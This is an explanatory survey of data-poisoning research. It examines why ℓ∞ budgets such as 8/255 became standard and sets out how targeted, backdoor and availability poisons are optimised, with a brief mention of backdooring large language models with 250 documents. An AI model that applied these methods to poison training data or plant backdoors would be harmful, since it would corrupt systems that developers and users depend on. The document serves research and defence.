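# Norm-bounded threat models in data poisoning, and whether they capture realistic attacks

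## What is data poisoning, and what does a norm budget limit?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through its training data. A training algorithm adjusts the internal numbers of a model, such as an image classifier, spam filter or chatbot, until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. Anyone who can change some of those examples or add new ones can influence how the finished model behaves without touching the model itself. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008.

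Opportunities for poisoning have grown since then because developers scrape the web, or keep whatever users upload, and end up with more data than anyone can check by hand. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2020) mention an image collection of about 9 million items and an Amazon product dataset of 233 million, both scraped from sources that are often unknown.

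Research on these attacks starts from a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In work on images, the attacker is very often allowed to make only a small change to each picture, as measured by a norm, a mathematical measure of size. The largest change allowed is the perturbation budget, written as ε (epsilon). This budget precisely limits the size of the change to each picture but leaves much else open.

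### What a poisoner wants

Targeted poisoning aims at a single input. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a security system that classifies images of luggage, and an attacker who wants one particular bag to pass as safe. The attacker makes minor changes to a small part of the training images. A human who checks the whole training set notices nothing, and the system works well in testing and in use until that bag comes through. In the paper's experiments on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs, the attack changed 0.1% of the training images and moved no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In one case the altered images were photographs of Labradors, and the trained network misclassified a chosen photograph of an otter.

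A backdoor works on any input that carries a trigger, a pattern the attacker adds when the model is in use. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the example of a vision system that fails to notice anyone wearing a shirt with a certain symbol. In the first such attack, BadNets (2017), researchers pasted a small patch onto some training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choice, so the model learned to connect the patch with that class. Backdoors can also be planted in large language models. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* describes a joint study by the AI company Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 tampered documents were enough to do so.

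Availability attacks lower a model's overall accuracy. They can be used for sabotage, but much of the recent work on images has a protective purpose. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proposes that people add faint noise to their photographs before posting them, so that a company that scrapes the photographs learns nothing useful from them. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, a standard network reached 94.77% accuracy after training on the original images and 19.93% after training on the altered ones, compared with 10% for random guessing.

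Poisoning differs from evasion, the better-known attack in which someone alters the input to a finished model, for instance by putting stickers on a road sign. Unlike evasion, poisoning changes the model, so its effects can last, as *SAGE* (2026), a recent paper on cleaning poisoned data, points out. In evasion, the model gets the altered image wrong, whereas in targeted poisoning the attacker alters some training images to make the model get a different, unaltered image wrong. A limit on the size of the change therefore applies to the Labradors but not to the otter, which can be as different from them as the attacker likes. Backdoors combine elements of both attacks, and according to NIST they are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and test data.

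### Clean labels

The attacker may or may not control the labels. In label flipping, the attacker leaves an image unchanged but gives it the wrong label. The attacker can't do this when someone else assigns the labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where an attacker can submit program files to a shared threat-intelligence platform but antivirus tools decide which files count as malicious. For face recognition, *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi and Huang, 2018) suggests that an attacker could leave a harmless-looking image on the web and wait for a data-collection bot to pick it up.

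A clean-label poison is a changed training example whose given label a human would still accept. With no limits on the attacker, as Geiping and colleagues remark, the obvious way to get an otter classified as a dog is to add the otter photograph to the training set with the label "dog", but a reviewer would catch that. If a perturbation budget lets the attacker shift each colour value in a Labrador photograph by only a few steps, the photograph still shows a Labrador and the label is still true. Forbidding label changes would not ensure this by itself, because the attacker could keep the label and replace the picture. The budget ensures it only if ε is small enough, and Schwarzschild and colleagues found that some attacks presented as clean-label had produced visibly distorted pictures.

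### Three ways to measure a change

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. Each is ordinarily a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. This is why a limit may be written as a fraction of 255. A limit of 8/255, about 0.031, lets each value change by up to eight steps on the original scale, so a red value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Notation varies between papers. Geiping and colleagues write ε = 8 for the same limit, and one older attack used 25.5/255, which equals 0.1.

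The change, written δ, is a list of 3,072 differences between the altered picture and the original. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), an influential paper on evasion, sets out the measures of δ's size that most of this literature uses.

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. How many values change makes no difference.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(Σ δᵢ²), or ordinary straight-line distance in 3,072 dimensions.
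- The ℓ0 measure is the number of entries that change at all, by however much. (Strictly it is not a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count where it was.)

For colour images, Carlini and Wagner measure ℓ0 by counting changed pixels, so a pixel counts once whether one of its colour values changes or all three do. Other authors count each changed value separately.

A norm ball is the set of all inputs within distance ε of an original. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the ball is a cube, because each value can change by up to ε independently of the others.

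Budgets in different norms are not comparable at sight, and it helps to work one case through. Take a CIFAR-10 image and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The biggest change in the ball moves all 3,072 values by the full eight steps, and its ℓ2 size is

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74.

*Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) uses an ℓ2 budget of 1 on the same images. Neither this budget nor an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is stricter in every case. If the attacker spreads the ℓ2 budget evenly over all 3,072 values, each can change by only 1/55.4 ≈ 0.018, or about 4.6/255, which is less than the ℓ∞ budget allows. But the attacker can also spread it unevenly. The same ℓ2 budget lets the attacker change about 1,000 values by the full 8/255 and leave the rest untouched, or change a single colour value from 0 to 255, which the ℓ∞ budget rules out.

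An ℓ2 budget's effect on each value also depends on the size of the image. On STL-10, whose images measure 96 × 96 pixels, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues raise their ℓ2 budget to 3. Spread evenly over 27,648 values, that is again 4.6/255 per value. An ℓ2 budget is therefore hard to interpret without the image size, whereas an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 limits each value to the same change in an image of any size.

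Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, so the ℓ2 size of the change is √3 ≈ 1.73. This is almost exactly the ℓ2 size of the largest change in the 8/255 ball, which alters every value in the image. But the one-pixel change has an ℓ∞ size of 1, about 32 times the 8/255 limit, and it is the smallest possible change under ℓ0.

| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Pixels changed |
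|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8 steps | 8/255 (0.031) | 1.74 | 1,024 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |

*One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an availability attack that alters one pixel per image. For each class, the attack searches all 1,024 pixel positions and the eight extreme colours for the combination that departs most, and most consistently, from the original images. It then sets that pixel to that colour in every image of the class. A ResNet-18 network trained on the altered images reached 15.56% accuracy on clean images, down from 94.01%. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 generally excludes this attack, while an ℓ0 budget of one pixel would allow it and exclude all the whole-image noise in the literature. The choice of norm therefore determines, to a considerable extent, which attacks a study can find.

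### The threat model as a set of datasets

With a norm in hand, the whole assumption fits in one line. Let D be the clean training set, N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of an input and its label. The attacker may hand over any dataset in the set

{ D′ = {(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)} : δᵢ ≠ 0 for at most m examples, and ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i }.

The attacker picks one member of this set, the developer trains on it, and the resulting model's behavior determines whether the attack succeeds. The share m/N is the poison fraction. The bound ε applies to each example separately. An attacker who may alter 50 CIFAR-10 images, 0.1% of the training set, can jointly choose 153,600 pixel values, each within the few steps ε permits.

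The formula sets two limits explicitly and implicitly sets two more to zero. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) defines all four: how many training examples may change, how much the features of each may change (for a picture, its colour values), how much its label may change, and how much the attacker may alter the input at test time. Each can be loose while the others are tight. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scheme for the training data, with familiar attacks as special cases. Setting the label limit to zero leaves only clean-label attacks, and setting the feature limit to zero leaves only label flipping.

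| Attack | Training examples | Feature change | Label change | Test-time change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | none | none | none | within a budget |
| Label flipping | up to m | none | yes | none |
| Clean-label targeted poisoning | up to m | within ε | none | none |
| BadNets-style backdoor | up to m | visible patch | yes | visible patch |
| Clean-label backdoor | up to m | within ε | none | trigger |
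| Unlearnable examples | often all | within ε | none | none |

The rows for backdoors show why the limits should be stated separately. In the hidden-trigger backdoor, one of the attacks that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested, the training images stay within 16/255 of their originals and carry no noticeable patch. At test time, the attacker pastes a coloured square of 8 × 8 pixels into the corner of the image, covering a sixteenth of a CIFAR-10 picture. The bound ε = 16/255 applies only to the changes in the training images, so it doesn't describe the square.

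Papers commonly state the limit on the number of examples as a poison fraction, which can be badly misleading. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the fraction at 1% while varying the size of the training set, and the attacks' success rose or fell with no consistent trend. Two attacks that both "poison 1%" of different datasets may therefore not be comparable. In the language-model study that ITPro describes, success depended on the absolute number of poisoned documents and stayed constant as the models and their clean training data grew.

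Rose and Oprea's attacker may alter examples but not insert or delete them. One reason for such a restriction is that a newly made picture has no original from which to measure a change, so ε cannot limit it. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, deal with this by defining a separate, unbounded attacker who can add or remove up to n examples of any kind. They concede that assuming a bounded attacker may not always be realistic, and mention the collection of user data as a way for an attacker to introduce poisoned examples.

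A norm budget also does not limit what the attacker knows, so two studies can both use ε = 8/255 and still assume very different attackers. Geiping and colleagues let the attacker know the architecture of the victim's network but not its random starting point. Both papers by Sosnin and colleagues assume the attacker knows everything, including the order in which the training algorithm will see the examples.

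### Three uses of the same ball

Papers with quite different purposes use the same inequality, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, so it helps to check what ε is for in each one.

In most attack papers, the norm budget is a guess at what an attacker can hide. A poisoner could change a colour value by 9 steps or by 90, but holds back for fear that someone will notice, so the right ε depends on who is looking and how carefully. Recent papers still rely on this guess. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), a backdoor method, imposes an ℓ∞ limit on its trigger to ensure "visual imperceptibility", and *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) focuses on imperceptible clean-label attacks as the more practical kind in the real world. Carlini and Wagner were more cautious. They wrote that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and they used their three norms mainly because earlier work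 had.

Papers on poisoning often begin with the observation that modern datasets are too big for anyone to inspect, and then use a norm ball to limit the attacker to changes that an inspector would miss. These premises are in some tension. They can each be true of different datasets, but where nobody inspects the data, there is no obvious reason to assume that an attacker would keep the changes that small.

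For someone protecting their own photographs, ε limits how much quality can be lost. Huang and colleagues want a protected selfie to stay free of obvious visual defects so that it still works as a profile picture, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues likewise keep ε small enough to preserve the example's usefulness. The owner decides how much damage is acceptable and doesn't have to guess what an inspector would notice. A professional photographer and someone posting a holiday snap would presumably choose different values. Huang and colleagues use 8/255 because earlier research on evasion treats changes of that size as imperceptible. That is stricter than their purpose requires, since a photograph with a little visible grain can still be a good profile picture.

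A defender can also use the ball to define which attacks a proof covers. Rose and Oprea call a prediction robust if it stays the same for every training set and test input that the attacker could produce within the stated limits, and a proof of this is called a certificate. For a certificate, ε need not relate to what humans can see. The defender wants ε to be as large as possible, whereas an attack looks more impressive with a smaller ε. The certificate does not apply to attacks outside the ball, so they cannot refute it. ε alone does not describe what the certificate covers, because allowing larger feature changes can reduce the number of poisoned examples that a model provably withstands. Rose and Oprea therefore chart the whole region of combined limits for which a prediction holds, whereas earlier work typically gave a single number for one limit.

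## Why did small norm balls become the standard in poisoning research?

Researchers had two reasons for limiting the size of a poison. A single enormous data point can ruin a simple model, so they capped how large an added point could be. For image classifiers, they required each poison to stay close to a genuine picture so that people checking the training data would not notice it. Both limits are written as a norm and a number, which makes them easy to confuse. Only the second led to the familiar 8/255, which researchers took from work on evasion without deriving it for poisoning.

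### Limits on added points

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) studies an attacker who can't edit the training data but can add to it, for example by sending malware to a honeypot, a decoy system that collects samples. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The attacker copies an example of one class, gives the copy the other class's label, and shifts it step by step in whichever direction most increases the model's loss, a measure of its errors.

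If the boundary is a straight line, this search has no natural end, because the loss can keep growing as the point moves away. The researchers therefore stop the search when the point strays too far from the training data, writing that "we bound the size of our attack points". In a two-dimensional demonstration with 25 training points per class, they confined the poison to a square from −4 to 4 on each axis, and the search ended in a corner. A bigger square would have allowed a higher loss. They needed no square for a type of curved boundary where a point's influence fades with distance.

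The simplest regression model shows the problem in full. Suppose someone fits a line through the origin, y = bx, by least squares, which means choosing the slope b that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The answer is b = Σxy / Σx². With 100 clean points, all at x = 1 and y = 1, the slope is 1. Now an attacker adds one point at x = M, y = −M. The slope becomes

b = (100 − M²) / (100 + M²).

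| Position of the one poison (M) | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 100 | −0.98 |

The poison makes up just under 1% of the data in every row, but it barely changes the model in the first row and reverses it in the last. The attacker would need 100 poisons at M = 1 to bring the slope down to 0. In general, one poison at distance M has the same effect as M² poisons at distance 1, so limiting the number of poisons achieves very little without also limiting their size.

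In *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) study Lasso, a form of regression that also picks out which input features matter. They let the attacker add k rows of data, each with an ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) of at most 1. They explain that without this cap, a single point could have an infinitely large effect and "play the role of a large dataset".

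The cap also helps establish their main result, that an attacker who has seen the training data can be much stronger than one who knows only the distribution it came from. An attacker with a limited norm can't put a lot of weight on every feature at once, so one who hasn't seen the data has to guess which feature is vulnerable, and will usually guess wrong.

Deng and colleagues add that the learning algorithm could enforce the cap itself, by clipping large values, and that a general filter could replace the norm. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, had already put the limit on the defender's side. Their defender throws out outliers before training, so the attacker gains nothing from points that the filter will catch. One filter, the "sphere", discards any example whose ℓ2 distance from the centre of its class exceeds a set radius. Another,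 the "slab", measures distance only along the line that joins the centres of the two classes. (In this paper ε stands for the poison fraction, a trap for anyone who comes to it from the image literature.)

The filters helped more on some datasets than on others. When the task was to tell a handwritten 1 from a 7, and an idealised filter knew the true class centres, no attack considered pushed the error above 4%, even with poisons equal to 30% of the clean data. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that already contains the poisons, so the attacker can shift the estimates. In that case, 30% poison raised the error on the digits to 40%.

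None of these limits has much to do with how a poison looks. When Biggio and colleagues attacked a digit classifier, the poison began as a 7 labelled "1", and the search straightened its lower stroke until it looked more like a 1. In their examples, adding one such point to a small training set raised error rates from 2–5% to 15–20%. The sphere filter is centred on the average of a whole class, and its radius has to be large enough to keep most of the clean examples, whereas the ball in modern image papers is centred on one picture and contains little besides near-copies of it.

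This first argument can't explain a figure like 8/255 either, because pixel values are already limited to the range 0 to 255. A 28 × 28 image of a digit, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, has an ℓ2 norm of at most 28. Whether a cap is needed also depends on the learner. In the example above, a learner that took the median of the ratios y/x would still return 1 however large M became.

### Poisons that pass for the original

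Koh and Liang, who also co-wrote the filter paper, took a different approach the same year in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). They describe their attack as mathematically equivalent to that of Biggio and colleagues, but object that the earlier attack had to change its training points in an obvious way. Other researchers had recently made test images that fooled a classifier while looking unchanged. Koh and Liang wanted to do the same with training images, and they call their method a "training-set analogue" of those attacks.

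The method starts from an ordinary training image and a test image that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. At each step it estimates how a small change to every pixel value would affect the model's loss on the test image, and moves each value slightly in the harmful direction. It then pulls the picture back to the nearest one that would still round to the same 8-bit values as the original, and retrains the model. Koh and Liang tried this on a network that distinguished dogs from fish, retraining only its top layer on 1,800 images. The network had classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Altering one training image flipped the prediction on 57% of those 591, and altering ten flipped all but one. (Each test image had its own attack.)

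Their limit is oddly strict, tighter than any later one. If the poison and the original round to the same 8-bit values, saving the poison as an ordinary 8-bit image erases the attack. The experiment shows more about how sensitive the model was than about what an attacker could upload.

Shafahi and Huang brought in the human labeller, who sees the poison only after the attacker has released it. To make a poison, the attacker picks a target image t, which the model should get wrong, and a base image b from the class that the model should wrongly choose. The attacker then looks for the picture x that minimises

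‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where f(x) is the network's internal description of x just before its final layer, and both norms are ℓ2. The first term pulls the poison towards the target as the network represents it. The second keeps it close to the base as a person sees it, so that the labeller gives it the base's label. There is no maximum change here. The constant β sets how heavily distance counts, and the authors tuned it until the result looked realistic enough to fool an unsuspecting observer.

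In a supplementary test, Shafahi and Huang replaced the penalty with a hard ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, which they attribute to Koh and Liang. The attack still succeeded every time on dogs and fish when only the last layer was retrained. It was harder when the whole network was retrained, and there they also blended the target into each poison at up to 30% opacity. This can change a colour value by as much as 0.3 × 255, or about 76 steps, more than nine times what an 8/255 limit allows. Shafahi and Huang thought the blend went unnoticed for some targets, but when Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created the attack, one of their examples was a cat that had become unrecognisable.

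In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) were also concerned about visible traces of the target. When they used the older method to turn pictures of hooks into poisons against a picture of a fish, one hook picture showed a fish's tail and another showed almost a whole fish. They argued that human workers would notice and act. Their own method uses several poisons that surround the target in the network's internal representation, so none of them has to imitate it closely. They also set a hard ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 (25.5/255) as the largest change that would be "not immediately perceptible". They report no measurement to support that figure, and Schwarzschild and colleagues later singled out one of the resulting aeroplane pictures as extremely noisy.

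By this point the requirement had become stricter, with little comment. Shafahi and Huang required only that a labeller would put the image in the right class. *MetaPoison* (2020), which reported the first clean-label attack on deep networks trained from scratch, describes clean-label poisons as images that "appear to be unmodified and labeled correctly". A heavy sepia filter, for example, plainly modifies a holiday photo, but nobody would label the photo differently. A small norm ball suits the requirement that an image look unmodified much better than the requirement that its label look correct.

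### How 8/255 arrived

In evasion research, the attacker usually looks for the change δ to a test image that most increases the model's loss while keeping ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The standard tool is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss and then clips the result to the permitted range. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2017), the usual citation, used the same procedure for adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs perturbed at each step to raise its error.

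Poisoning researchers knew this literature well. Zhu and colleagues write out the evasion problem with its ℓ∞ limit, citing Madry, to explain why poisoning is harder. The clean-label backdoor attack of 2018 uses an evasion attack as its first step. The attacker perturbs a training image to raise a model's loss on it, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, and then adds a small patch. Two of the paper's three authors, Dimitris Tsipras and Aleksander Madry, had also co-written the 2017 paper, so it is unsurprising that they kept the norm limit when they reused the method.

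16/255 also enters the poisoning literature here, at least among the attacks that Schwarzschild and colleagues reviewed. They report that the clean-label backdoor and the 2019 hidden-trigger backdoor were both originally tested with a limit of 16/255, and that 8/255 was the smallest limit either paper considered. (Their appendix is inconsistent about their re-creation of the second attack, with one passage giving its limit as 16/255 and another implying 8/255.) Geiping and colleagues then gave ε ≤ 16 as an example of a suitable bound.

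| Work | Year | Limit on the change to each image |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | 2017 | must round to the same 8-bit values |
| Shafahi and Huang, main method | 2018 | ℓ2 penalty, no maximum |
| Clean-label backdoor | 2018 | ℓ∞, 16/255 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2019 | ℓ∞, 25.5/255 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 2019 | ℓ∞, 16/255 |
| Geiping and colleagues | 2020 | ℓ∞, for example up to 16/255 |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, benchmark | 2020 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |

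Schwarzschild and colleagues wanted to end this disorder with a benchmark, a shared test with fixed rules. One rule was that every poison must stay within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 from its original. They explained that they were "borrowing from common practice in the evasion attack and defense literature", citing Madry and colleagues. A year later, Huang and colleagues took 8/255 from the same source for unlearnable examples.

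The justification is therefore a citation, and following it back doesn't lead to a study of people who check training data. As the previous section mentioned, Carlini and Wagner chose their norms for evasion mainly because earlier authors had used them. An evasion attacker has to get one altered picture past whoever or whatever is watching at that moment, while a poisoner's pictures sit among thousands or millions of others and may get a quick glance from a paid labeller, or none at all. A realistic limit for poisoning could therefore be much looser than 8/255, or it could be tighter if the defender runs software that compares each file with a known original. Evasion research didn't address this question, so it can't settle which is right.

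### Do the reasons hold up?

Besides precedent, researchers have four reasons for using a small ball. They state some of them, and the others are visible mainly in how their methods work.

The most common reason for using a small norm ball is that it serves as a proxy for clean labels. Geiping and colleagues say their bound "enforces" clean-label attacks, which is reasonable if ε is small enough that the labels remain correct. A program can check a norm instantly, whereas having people relabel thousands of poisons for every experiment would be slow and expensive.

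But the ball leaves out many pictures whose labels are still correct. Brightening every pixel in a photograph of a dog by 20 steps puts it at an ℓ∞ distance of 20/255 from the original, well outside the benchmark's limit, but the label "dog" still applies. Shafahi and Huang suggest more dangerous examples in their supplement. An attacker could put the target aeroplane in the sky behind a frog, or add Bob to group photographs that already include Alice, so that a system later mistakes Bob for her. The labels "frog" and "Alice" remain true, or close enough to be accepted, though the edited pictures lie outside any small ball around the originals. A limit of 8/255 is therefore a conservative test that works well for certifying that a given poison is clean, but it poorly describes the full range of what a clean-label attacker might do.

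The need to compare attacks fairly is a more plausible explanation. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that, before the benchmark, Zhu and colleagues had compared their attack, which had an ℓ∞ limit, with Shafahi and Huang's, which had only an ℓ2 penalty. If one attacker may change the pictures more than the other, a higher success rate doesn't show that the method is better. When Schwarzschild and colleagues limited the attacks to changes of at most 8/255, success rates fell sharply, so the size of the changes had clearly accounted for some of the earlier success.

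This is a good argument for a common limit, but not for 8/255 in particular, since 6/255 or 12/255 would have been just as fair. A shared ε also isn't enough to make a comparison fair. The benchmark also fixes the number of poisons (500 when training from scratch on CIFAR-10), the models, and the size of the backdoor patch (5 × 5 pixels). Attacks that blur or crop images can't be compared on equal terms, however well they work. The standard is also partly self-reinforcing, because once a benchmark exists, anyone with a new attack has to use its limit to get a comparable score. Geiping and colleagues were already reporting results on the benchmark in 2020.

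Norm limits are also attractive because they are easy to program. Nearly all these attacks improve a poison in many small steps, and after each step the program must bring the picture back within the limit, an operation called projection. For the ℓ∞ norm this takes one line of code. If the limit is 8 and a step has moved a red value from 100 to 117, the program sets it to 108, and it adjusts every other value independently in the same way. For ℓ2, the program multiplies the whole change δ by ε/‖δ‖ whenever its norm exceeds ε. Zhu and colleagues describe their limit as just "a clip operation".

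The ℓ2 penalty in Shafahi and Huang's main method sets no hard limit on how far a pixel can move. Each correction takes a weighted average of the new picture and the original. If the original has a weight of one fifth, a pixel that has moved from 100 to 117 is pulled back to 113.6, and the next step may move it further away. The attacker therefore has to adjust β, which controls the penalty, and check the results. Perceptual metrics, which try to measure how different two images look to people, usually have no simple projection either. The ease of projecting onto an ℓ∞ ball probably explains much of the popularity of ℓ∞. But that ease is a feature of researchers' optimisation methods and is not evidence about attackers, who can edit a picture in any program they like.

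The last reason is that without some limit on the attacker there would be hardly any problem to study. Geiping and colleagues remark that an unlimited attacker could just submit the otter labelled "dog". Deep networks can fit almost arbitrary training data, so the network would learn the mistake. Shafahi and Huang had made the same point two years earlier, calling this a "straightforward one-shot attack" for anyone who controls the labels. If the attacker can't do this, the question is whether slightly altered images of Labradors can push the network in the same direction as the mislabelled otter would have. Geiping and colleagues build their method around that question.

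In both lines of work, researchers added a limit to rule out a trivial attack, then studied the attacks that were left. In the least-squares example, the trivial attack is one point at a huge distance. In image classification, it is the target with a false label.

A norm ball is only one way to rule out the trivial attack, and whether it is needed depends on when the images are labelled. If an honest labeller sees the otter after the attacker releases it, they will label it "otter" and the attack will fail without a norm ball. If the images already have labels, the attacker can replace a Labrador with the otter and keep the label "dog", so only someone who looks at the images will catch the change. Geiping and colleagues assume that someone does look, and say that flipped labels and blended-in targets can work but are easy to detect. If nobody inspects the dataset, the trivial attack is still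 available and takes less effort than an attack that stays within a norm ball.

A small norm ball makes the attacker's problem harder, which is a sound reason to use one when studying attacks, but not when evaluating defences. Every poison within 8/255 of its original is also available to an attacker with a limit of 16/255, or with no limit. If an attack succeeds inside the small ball, then, other things being equal, less restricted attackers can succeed too, and the defender learns that checking labels by eye is not enough. But a defence that stops every attack inside the ball may do nothing against a poison outside it, so testing only inside the ball can make defences look better than they are.

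### The convention in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have kept the perturbation budgets that were in use by 2020. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, from October 2025, allows 16/255 for backdoors and 8/255 for availability attacks. It even includes the bound in its description of poisoning attacks, which it says "modify the training data within a small perturbation budget". Taken literally, that description would exclude label flipping, the patches of BadNets and all of the attacks by Biggio and colleagues.

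Their experiments show how conventional those figures have become. The paper is about adding a watermark, a hidden signal that tells authorised users the data contains poison. The watermark gets its own perturbation budget, equal to the poison's. The paper notes that when a third party adds the watermark after the poisoning, the two changes can add up, so a colour value in a backdoor experiment could move by as much as 32/255. If 16/255 were the largest change people overlook, doubling it should require checking the images again, but the theory treats it only as a larger total budget.

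The density-aware backdoor attack mentioned earlier, from May 2026, keeps the norm bound but drops the clean labels that the bound was supposed to protect. *DSA* (Wang, Li and Wong, 2026) limits the trigger to 4/255, half the benchmark's figure, but its attacker also changes the label of every poisoned image to one target class. The attacker picks the images at random, so about nine in ten would get a false label in a dataset with ten equally common classes. A reviewer who compared pictures with labels would see a ship marked "aeroplane" whether the pixels had moved by 4 steps or by none. The limit could still help the attacker against someone who looks at the pictures without their labels, or who sees triggered inputs once the model is in use.

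Wang and colleagues don't use the limit to make attacks comparable in that paper either. They give all the attacks the same poison fraction, target class and training procedure, but run the rival attacks at the default settings from the original papers. Those rivals include BadNets, which pastes a patch onto the picture, and another attack that blends a translucent pattern over it. They argue that "the input space budget constraint is not enough", because a defender can still easily remove an imperceptible trigger by further training on clean data. They therefore add an objective that steers poisoned images towards regions where the model has seen few clean examples, while keeping the ℓ∞ limit and the usual projection after each step.

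## How can changes this small corrupt a trained model?

A shift of 8/255 in one colour value makes almost no difference to a trained network, but a poisoner can choose thousands of such shifts for their combined effect on training. The attacker then has to solve an optimisation problem whose objective depends on the result of the victim's whole training run.

### The two-level problem

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, write the problem for an availability attack in two lines. The attacker picks the changes δ to

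maximise E[ L(F(x; θ(δ)), y) ] over clean examples (x, y), with every ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where θ(δ) stands for the parameters that

minimise Σ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over the training set.

Here F(x; θ) is the output of a network with parameters θ, its internal numbers, and L is the loss. The first line describes the attacker, who wants the trained network to do badly on clean images. The second describes the victim, who trains on the altered data. In a targeted attack the first line changes, and the attacker minimises the loss on a single image, such as the otter with the label "dog". The norm ball limits δ and is not part of the victim's training.

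For simple models, an attacker can often solve this exactly. In the least-squares example of the previous section, the attacker could substitute the formula for the fitted slope into the first line and read off the effect of moving a poison. A deep network has no such formula. Its parameters result from thousands of training steps, each starting where the last one ended, so to learn how one pixel affects the finished network, the attacker must trace that pixel's influence back through all of them. This calculation yields only one small improvement to the poisons, after which the attacker has to train the network again and repeat it.

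The obvious way to trace influence through training is to store every intermediate result. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) puts the storage needed at terabytes even for MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits. MetaPoison, the 2020 attack on networks trained from scratch, avoided this by tracing influence through only two training steps at a time, averaged over 24 networks. Even so, Geiping and colleagues calculate that it took as much computation as about 8,900 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, and that ImageNet would take over 500 days on one graphics processor.

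Engstrom and colleagues have since made the exact calculation practical. Their algorithm saves a few snapshots of the training run and re-runs the steps between them when it needs the intermediate states. For a run of 1,000 steps, split repeatedly into ten parts, this takes about as much compute as four training runs and stores about 30 snapshots instead of 1,000.

The exact gradients were mostly useless at first. With standard training procedures they were often infinite, because the trained model responded so erratically to small changes in the data. The researchers had to smooth the training procedure, for instance by reordering layers and scaling down the network's output, before they could use the gradients. They then cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78% by corrupting a small fraction of the images. The best earlier attack of this kind had only lowered it to 91%. Their attacker knows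 the victim's learning algorithm, and their statement of the problem limits how many images change but sets no norm limit on each one. The result shows that progress on the two-level problem is possible for deep networks, but its setting differs considerably from that of most norm-bounded attacks, which solve an easier problem instead.

### Imitating a mislabelled image

Gradient matching, the method in *Witches' Brew*, makes the altered Labradors push the network's parameters the way the mislabelled otter would have. The gradient of the loss on an example gives the direction of that push. Call the gradient for the otter with the label "dog" g, and the sum of the poisons' gradients h. The attacker minimises

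B = 1 − (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖),

which is 0 when the two point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposed. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction because the lengths of gradients vary enormously over the course of training.

The attacker uses one network already trained on clean data and never changes its parameters. The attacker starts by adding a random change inside the norm ball to each chosen Labrador image, then computes B, adjusts the pixels to reduce it, and projects the changes back into the norm ball. The researchers repeat the last three steps 250 times from each of eight random starts and keep the set of poisons with the lowest B. On ImageNet, the procedure takes under four hours on a graphics processor.

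Without the projection, the calculation would produce the trivial attack again, because a copy of the otter matches the otter's gradient exactly in any network.

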